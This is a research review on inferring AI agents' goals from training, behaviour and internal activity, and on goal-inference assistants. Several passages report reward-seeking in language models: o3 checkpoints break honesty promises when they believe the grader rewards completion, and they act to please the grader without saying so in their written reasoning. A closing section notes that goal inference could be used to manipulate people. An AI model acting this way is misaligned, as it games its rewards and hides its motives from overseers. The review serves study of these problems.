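Developers know things about an AI agent that nobody knows about another person, including the reward they used, the situations it trained in and every number in its network. This knowledge can serve as a prior because some goals are more likely than others to result from a given course of training. The prior does not settle which goal the agent has, since an agent can earn its training reward while pursuing something else that coincided with the reward during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

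### When the observer knows the goal but not the beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines what it will do in another. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and takes the action that is best according to this model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where it trained. The observer sees the decisions, the results and how well each result meets the agent's goal. Unlike the observer in the corridor, this one knows the agent's goal but is uncertain about its beliefs.

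Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to get well. Blood pressure, which has two levels here, affects the outcome:

| Patients in training | Get well with treatment 0 | Get well with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at level 1 (40% of patients) | Half | All |
| Blood pressure at level 0 (60% of patients) | A third | A third |

Suppose a hospital wants to use this AI for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Treatment 1 always worked at that level in the training data, but 60% of these patients would naturally be at level 0, and they may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness. The training data do not show how either treatment works on this 60% once a drug has changed their blood pressure. If the AI believes that treatment 0 would cure all of the 60% and treatment 1 none,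 it expects treatment 0 to cure 20% + 60% = 80% of all the patients and treatment 1 to cure 40%. If it believes the reverse, it expects 20% and 100%. Both beliefs fit the training data, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

In this simple case, Bellot and colleagues' theorem says that the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

P(well and level 1 | treatment 1) > P(well and level 1 | treatment 0) + 1 − P(level 1)

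The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from treatment 1, and the right side is the highest it could expect from treatment 0. Here they are 0.4 and 0.8, so the condition fails. If 80% of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.6, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new situation if the conditions there were common in training.

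Watching an agent grounded in several environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have. But if the agent learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

The uncertainty grows if training gave the agent a substitute for the intended goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI whose idea of health agrees at least 90% of the time with a good result on the intended measure. The lowest advantage it could see in treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two goals are related, the figure is −1, which means the observer knows nothing. To predict such an agent, an observer needs to know which substitutes training is likely to produce.

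### Predicting goals from the course of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find an object in eight-by-eight mazes. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, and was red, blue or black. They trained twelve agents on a single object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object. This gave 96 more agents, each with its own sequence of goals. To test which objects the agents had learned to pursue, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. They ran 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour and new shapes, 100 times each.

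The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, even though training had not determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and assumed that a bigger difference in scores made a choice more predictable, which is the Boltzmann rule again. Scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its usual choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time.

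Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The preference for shape probably reflects the design of the networks, since earlier research had found that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape. An agent trained on one object and then another still valued the features of the first, even if the second shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

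Brown and Young's *latent policy gradients* method predicts these preferences from the training sequence alone. Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest, and its value to the agent is

value = φ · S w

The ten numbers in w represent what the agent has learned so far. The table S represents how strongly each feature influences learning and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. For each stage of training, the method adjusts w in small steps that make a simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. When no other object is present in training, w ends up close to

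w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − value of the goal) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here φ describes the goal, its value is the one it had before this stage, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. The constant τ limits how reliable the simulated agent becomes. Training stops changing w when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 with Brown and Young's fitted numbers. The next stage starts from the new w, so earlier goals persist. If the next goal shares a feature with the last one, its value may already be close to 1/τ, and its new features then gain little.

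Putting the fitted numbers into this rule gives the following predictions for a maze with a black ring and a red cross:

| Training | Value of black ring | Value of red cross | Chance of choosing the ring over the cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −2.05 | 1.43 | 3% |
| Black ring only | 1.43 | −1.70 | 96% |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1.43 | 1.10 | 58% |
| Black ring, then red cross | 1.23 | 1.43 | 45% |

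Agents that had just been trained on black rings would look the same in mazes with only a black ring, whether or not they had earlier been trained on red crosses. Someone who knew their training history would expect the two groups to behave very differently once a red cross appeared.

The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' usual choice in 87.7% of pairs, leaving out near-ties. The scores did only slightly better, at 89.7%, even though they used each agent's own choices. Brown and Young measured the 87.7% on the same data they used to fit the method, but the method also did better than the alternatives on training sequences left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the choices of agents with two.

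A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments used one network design and one learning algorithm, with goals that had only two features. It is unclear how to list the relevant features of a language model's goals.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect some policies to appear earlier in training than others. Its theory predicts that training moves from simple policies that lose a lot of reward to complex ones that lose little, and a grid-world experiment showed this pattern. The right strength for a simplicity prior may therefore depend on how long the agent has trained.

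### Testing for a goal that ordinary behaviour cannot reveal

During training, an automated process called a grader scores a language model's answers. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Measured as in the corridor example, each action in these cases provides zero nats of evidence about which goal the model has, so observing more actions does not help.

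Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish models that follow their developers from *reward-seekers*, which follow the grader, by changing what a model believes about each. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often if it believes that the leadership prefers completion, while a reward-seeker should break it more often if it believes that the grader rewards completion.

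The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences, such as which style of quotation marks to use. Documents describing a disagreement between two parties other than the grader had a fairly constant effect, so the model had not simply become easier to influence. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

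Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

This test resembles the experiments that Amin and Singh proposed, but it changes the agent's beliefs instead of its environment. Like those experiments, it can distinguish only goals that lead to different behaviour in the test. It does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between wanting reward for the whole training episode, wanting the reward that follows a single action, and wanting influence after deployment. A model with any of these goals might side with the grader in this test. The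 tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model would behave.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A theory of which behaviours spread in training would give observers a prior before they ran any tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict this spread. The report measures how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far its average reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The equation uses these measurements and a constant for the training method to calculate how the behaviour's log-odds change. It predicted whether training would make particular kinds of misbehaviour more or less common under different reward functions. The report also compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

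The arithmetic resembles Bayes' rule, with reward advantage in place of evidence. If each batch of training adds 0.02 to a behaviour's log-odds, a behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000 becomes as common as its alternatives after about 345 batches. One that starts at 1 in a million needs only twice as many. So even a behaviour that is very rare at first can take over if it keeps its advantage.

When two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, the model's starting point may matter more. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training can amplify whichever approach the model already used more.

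Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because what a model learns in one environment about how to score well with the grader can carry over to others.

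For example, suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1% of the training. A general strategy that benefits fully from training in one environment, and a tenth as much from training in each of the others, gets the equivalent of 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.9%. With a single environment, both would get 100%.

In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking spreads if the model either gains an advantage from thinking about the grader or quickly gets better at it, and if these gains carry over to other environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including a strict division between attempts that involve reward-seeking and attempts that don't. A commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied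 training is therefore a reason to expect general strategies, but only further evidence can show whether reward-seeking is one of them.

### Language models that know more than their actions show

Arghal and colleagues also compared their language model's moves with the best possible ones in grids of different sizes. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door made a key necessary, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. These results suggest that the model was pursuing the goal it had been given but was limited by its ability, although its attraction to the key when it was useless does not fit this explanation neatly.

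To test whether the model's wrong moves came from errors in how it represented the grid, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks pointless on the real grid may therefore make sense given the goal's position on that map.

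*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 moves by the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its situation, and applied a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning to its moves, assuming that it was Boltzmann-rational and looked one step ahead. In new situations, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves when based on its internal activity before it reasoned, and 45.2% when based on its activity afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The method did much better when trained on an optimal planner's moves. The model's internal activity therefore contained useful information about the task that its own moves often did not reflect.

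The *belief–action gap* is the value that the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one given its estimated beliefs. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes' accuracy at identifying the model's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it knew more than it improved the information that the probes could read. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on inferred values that predict fewer than half of the model's moves.

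In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. An observer using inverse planning might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know about the wall or wanted to stay where it was. Treating such moves as random noise avoids this mistake only if they are random. If a model systematically fails to use some of what it knows, even a long record of its actions will give a false picture of its beliefs or goals.

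### Are goals in the agent or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They imagine a mouse that walks through a maze to some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition to the description of its goal, and there may be no fact about the mouse that determines where to stop. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits the system.

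They raise two further objections to looking for goals inside a network. Different networks, or different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal in completely different ways. A goal may also depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese by searching for "something yellow", without representing cheese.

To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lacked the information, because someone could probably have identified most networks' tasks by testing each network on examples of both. But it does show that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights.

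People who treat goals as predictive tools can accept much of this. For them, a goal is a good description if it predicts what the system will do, and more than one description may be good. If "wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" predict the same behaviour wherever someone plans to use the system, they need not choose between them. If the predictions differ, testing the system with a yellow block that isn't cheese will show which description predicts better. Brown and Young's scores work this way, since they predict choices between new objects without any claim about how a network stores its preferences. Kosoy's requirement that a goal be much simpler than the behaviour it explains would also exclude descriptions with endless added conditions.

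Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this reply, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions and use such measures only where appropriate. But under this reply, an inferred goal is only as trustworthy as the predictions based on it. Developers most want to know what an AI system will do in situations they can't safely test, and Bellot and colleagues show that good predictions in training may not carry over to those situations.

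### What evidence from inside the network adds

Internal evidence can distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour. In the medical example, if an observer could read what the AI expected each treatment to do once blood pressure was fixed, they would know which one it would choose. If a language model moves away from its goal, a probe may show that the model represented the goal's location incorrectly, in which case the move is not evidence of a different goal.

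However, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. When Okcu and colleagues altered the internal activity that their probes could read, they gained only limited control over the model's next move. Replacing part of its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated a choice, the preference almost always settled before that statement, typically by 523 tokens.

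A model's reasoning can also leave out its motives. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without writing about it.

Internal evidence adds another likelihood to Bayes' rule, the probability of seeing this activity or text if the model has a given goal. Researchers can estimate this probability only from systems whose goals they already know, for example because they trained those goals in. Højmark and colleagues checked their belief test on such models before applying it to o3. If other networks represent the same goal differently, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, a probe that works on the known systems may miss that goal in a new one.

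## Do better assumptions about goals make AI systems serve people better?

Most experiments on goal inference score a method on whether it finds the right goal, or on how closely it matches people's judgments. Very few measure whether anyone gets better help as a result. Those that do often simulate the person receiving the help, and studies with real people tend to be small.

Inferring a person's goal correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping them. An assistant can usefully open a door without knowing which of the two rooms behind it the person wants to reach. It may also identify the goal only when the person has almost finished, which is too late to help.

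### Combining what people do with what they say

An instruction can reveal a goal before anyone has acted. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed people a human and a robot working together in mazes with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The human wanted one gem and began with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" In one maze, the human could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was closer to a red door, so the request suggested that the human wanted the yellow or blue gem.

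Their model treats the human and the robot as a single Boltzmann-rational agent with a shared plan, and assumes that the human mentions the important steps of that plan. A version of GPT-3 estimates how likely someone with a given plan is to use these words:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

The table shows the average probability given to the true gem in 20 scenarios.

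| Observer | Before any movement | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction mattered most at the start, when an assistant could still save the person some work. The model's inferences correlated at about 0.97 with those of the 60 people who saw the instructions. However, the experiment tested only what an onlooker could infer, and nobody received help.

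Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the onlooker into an assistant called CLIPS. It updates its probabilities in the style of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of action = Σ P(goal | words, actions) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

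Suppose someone asks an assistant to open a red door, and there are two. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting the green gem and 0.3 to them wanting the blue one. Opening the nearer door leaves 6 steps to the green gem and 20 to the blue one, an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2. Opening the other door leaves 9 steps to either gem, so the assistant opens that one, even though the nearer door is better for the more likely goal.

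CLIPS also ignores its own actions when it infers the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person wanted something they could get without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems, such as setting a table. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that this means three of each. The table gives plan lengths relative to those with CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer.

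| Assistant | Probability of true goal, mazes | Plan length, mazes | Probability of true goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Uses only the instructions | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Uses only the actions | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Follows the instructions literally | – | 1.54–1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 0.29 | – | – | – |

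One hundred people also judged maze problems and said how the robot should help. CLIPS's choices correlated with theirs at 0.96, and GPT-4V's at 0.11.

Assistants that inferred the goal more accurately usually made shorter plans. In the household problems, however, the assistant that used only instructions gave the true goal a higher probability than the one that used only actions, but its plans were no shorter.

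The 100 people were judges, and a program played the person receiving help. The program followed a joint plan towards its goal, much as CLIPS assumes people do, so a real person who divided the work differently might benefit less. The results also compare the assistants only with one another, not with working alone.

### Helping in real time

CLIPS calculates a plan for every possible goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead trained small language models to give a list of likely goals and their probabilities directly. The training needs no labels saying what anyone wanted. For each goal i on its list, the model gives a probability qᵢ, and it earns the reward

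Σ qᵢ × [ln P(actions | goal i) + ln P(goal i) − ln qᵢ]

The first term of the reward favours goals that explain the behaviour, the second favours plausible goals, and the third discourages the model from settling on one goal too soon. For any fixed list of goals, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. A planner supplied the likelihoods in a grid world, and a language model supplied them in a simulated household. After training, the model can infer goals without the planner or the language model.

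Zhang and colleagues measured how much faster a simulated person finished a task with a helper than without one.

| Model inferring the goal | Time saved measure (speedup), grid world | Speedup, household |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| The same model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini kept changing their guesses about the goal, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up before the task ended. Both models had to answer without reasoning at length because the helper had to act in real time, and neither is now among the newest.

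Removing parts of the method showed which assumptions mattered in the household. Without the prior over goals, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. It fell to 10.3% when the model was limited to one goal, and to 5.2% without the term that discourages early certainty. Preserving uncertainty therefore contributed more than information about which goals were plausible. The prior still helped by counting against overly broad goals, since a goal that included every object in the house would explain almost any action.

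Twelve people then did four of the household tasks themselves. Their speedup was 2.6% with the untrained model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that better goal inference helps people, because the rest of the helper stayed the same. The experiment also shows that a large general-purpose model could provide similar help without this training.

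An assistant that is unsure can also ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that does so when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting:

−Σ P(goal) ln P(goal) > C × ln(number of plausible goals)

C is high just after the robot asks a question and falls with time. If four dishes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the left side is 1.19. When C is 0.9, the right side is 1.25, so the robot doesn't ask. When C has fallen to 0.5, the right side is 0.69, and the robot might ask whether the person wants red or white sauce. A language model proposes the dishes, so the robot needs no fixed list. In tests that were mostly simulated cooking tasks, Ghose and colleagues report significantly fewer mistakes than with methods that used only actions or only language.

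### Better test scores without better conversations

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four techniques that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests also improve conversations with users. Two change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two train the model further. Gong and colleagues applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both fairly old models.

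No technique produced a statistically significant improvement when simulated users wanted help with school subjects, code or documents. On the school subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without any technique and 83.4% with the best one. All four techniques slightly lowered Llama's overall accuracy. Users have often already stated their goal in these tasks, so the hard part may be the mathematics or the code.

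Simulated emotional-support conversations improved a little. On one set, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompting technique. But further training significantly lowered Llama's ethics ratings, by up to 0.40 points.

One hundred people then chose a personal topic, such as a job crisis, and ranked the replies of different versions of one of the models over three rounds. They showed no significant preference for any version, so higher scores on stories about other people's minds were a poor guide to whether a model would be more useful. Gong and colleagues suggest that the gains were too small for people to notice, and that people wanted different things from the conversation. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it tested general theory-of-mind techniques rather than inverse planning.

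### Do human-like representations reduce the data needed?

Another kind of inductive bias is which things a system treats as similar. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The two know the same materials but group them so differently that the alchemist would probably learn little from the demonstration.

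Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe a representation by its answers to questions of the form "Is a closer to b than to c?" A teacher explains a new object by answering such questions. If the learner's own representation disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of them, each answer carries at most

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to this amount:

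| Share of questions on which teacher and learner agree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 |

A learner that disagrees with the teacher almost every time can learn as quickly as one that almost always agrees, provided it knows to reverse each answer. Likewise, in the corridor, an observer who knew that β was −1 would learn as much from each step as one who knew that β was 1.

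To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Each model had to learn new categories from between one and 80 examples. The most human-like models learned best, and the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. The accuracy of already trained models on unusual images followed the same pattern:

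| Test images | Five most human-like models | Five closest to average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Human-like representations are therefore one good bias among several, and making a model slightly more human-like could make it worse. The theorem may not be the reason, though, because a model can be among the least human-like of 491 without reversing most human judgments. Models of the same design also tended to cluster together. All the BEiT models, for example, were very unlike humans but learned well from few examples, perhaps because of something else in their design or training.

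The measure explained about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. Its effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images people had compared. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also expect human-like representations to help little with problems that people understand poorly, such as protein folding.

### Learning values from ratings

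Human-like representations are a more natural fit for learning human values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities. Other people rated how similar the actions were.

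A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices, each from ten randomly selected actions. After each choice, it received a score close to the chosen action's average human rating. It learned on only 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. The program predicted the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones, using a fixed table of similarities taken from a language model. Wynn and colleagues repeated this with tables from different language models, some closer to human judgments than others.

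For morality, the correlation between how human-like a table was and the program's average score was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. The second figure rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between old and new actions, which their theory had predicted would matter most. On new actions, the correlation was positive for nine of the ten qualities, all except difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who is doing it.

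In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues compared the human similarity ratings with a table based only on the length of each description. While learning, the program chose an action rated below 50 for morality about 38 times in 1,000 with the human ratings and 594 times with the length-based table. On new actions, it did so 18 times with the human ratings and 438 times with the length-based table.

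More human-like tables did not always reduce bad choices during learning. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, they were associated with slightly more actions rated below 50, the cutoff for a bad choice. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated just below the cutoff, and that severely bad choices became rarer as the tables became more human-like.

The advantage also shrank with stronger systems. When nine language models chose actions directly, most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between human-like representations and average score was only 0.1. These models had probably learned common moral judgments already, so they had little room to improve. The program learned from explicit scores, so the experiment does not show that human-like representations help a system infer values from behaviour.

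*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how learning one value affects others in larger models. The researchers trained four language models on one value at a time from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They measured the effect of training on one value as the share of the gap to 100% that it closes in how often the model follows another. For example, a rise from 40% to 55% closes a quarter of the gap, so the effect is 0.25.

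Similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, about half the highest possible with a measure of this kind. Developers who want to know what else a model will learn from training on honesty may therefore learn more by examining its internal activity when it applies honesty than by comparing written definitions. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such side effects can be harmful. For instance, training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

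### Small tests with known answers

These experiments are small compared with everyday life. CLIPS chose among four gems or up to 12 household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that checking every goal, plan and command will stop working as their number grows, so they suggest sampling the most likely ones instead. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and warn against using their 50 actions to certify that a model is safe or moral.

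Larger tests are appearing. *Act2Intention* (2026) covers 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions in 52 phone apps, some of them generated automatically. Researchers can use a test of this size to check whether a system recognises many kinds of intention, but they need a separate experiment to find out whether people appreciate the help.

Larger studies would still have the problem that every task has a right answer chosen in advance. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a careful study in which 16 people built a structure in the game Minecraft under four conditions: alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an expert human. Participants could see the target structure, but the assistants could not. Having a fixed target makes it possible to measure help fairly, but people outside a laboratory may not know exactly what they want, or may change their minds when they see the result.

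An average rating also hides disagreement between people and the reasons behind each person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a reward function loses important information by reducing a hierarchy of values to a single scale. For example, someone may value jogging only because it keeps them healthy. A high score for jogging does not record that reason, so an assistant relying on the score might encourage them to run on an injured knee.

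### Using the same inference to manipulate

A system that knows what someone wants can also use that knowledge against them. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost to the person. Reversing the sign of that cost would make it pick the action that hinders them most, without changing how it infers their goal. A seller who can accurately estimate how much a customer wants something could use the estimate to raise the price. Slater and colleagues tested how well language models could move objects and people to give characters particular beliefs, a skill that could be used to help people or to exploit them.

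Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse systems like theirs for manipulation, surveillance or unwanted profiling, and that mistaken inferences could lead to inappropriate help or reduce people's autonomy. They say responsible use requires transparency, users' consent and careful evaluation in real settings. The training method doesn't enforce these conditions, so whoever runs the system has to meet them.

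Some features of the method could help both beneficial uses and misuse. Because it needs no labels, anyone with enough recordings of behaviour could train a similar system, even if the people recorded never agreed to it. A small model can run on a person's own device, which could keep their data private, but also makes misuse cheaper and harder to detect.

A system that asks questions, as Ghose and colleagues' robot does, at least shows people that it is trying to work out what they want and lets them correct it. This protects them only if the system then uses their answers in their interest, which accurate goal inference does not guarantee.
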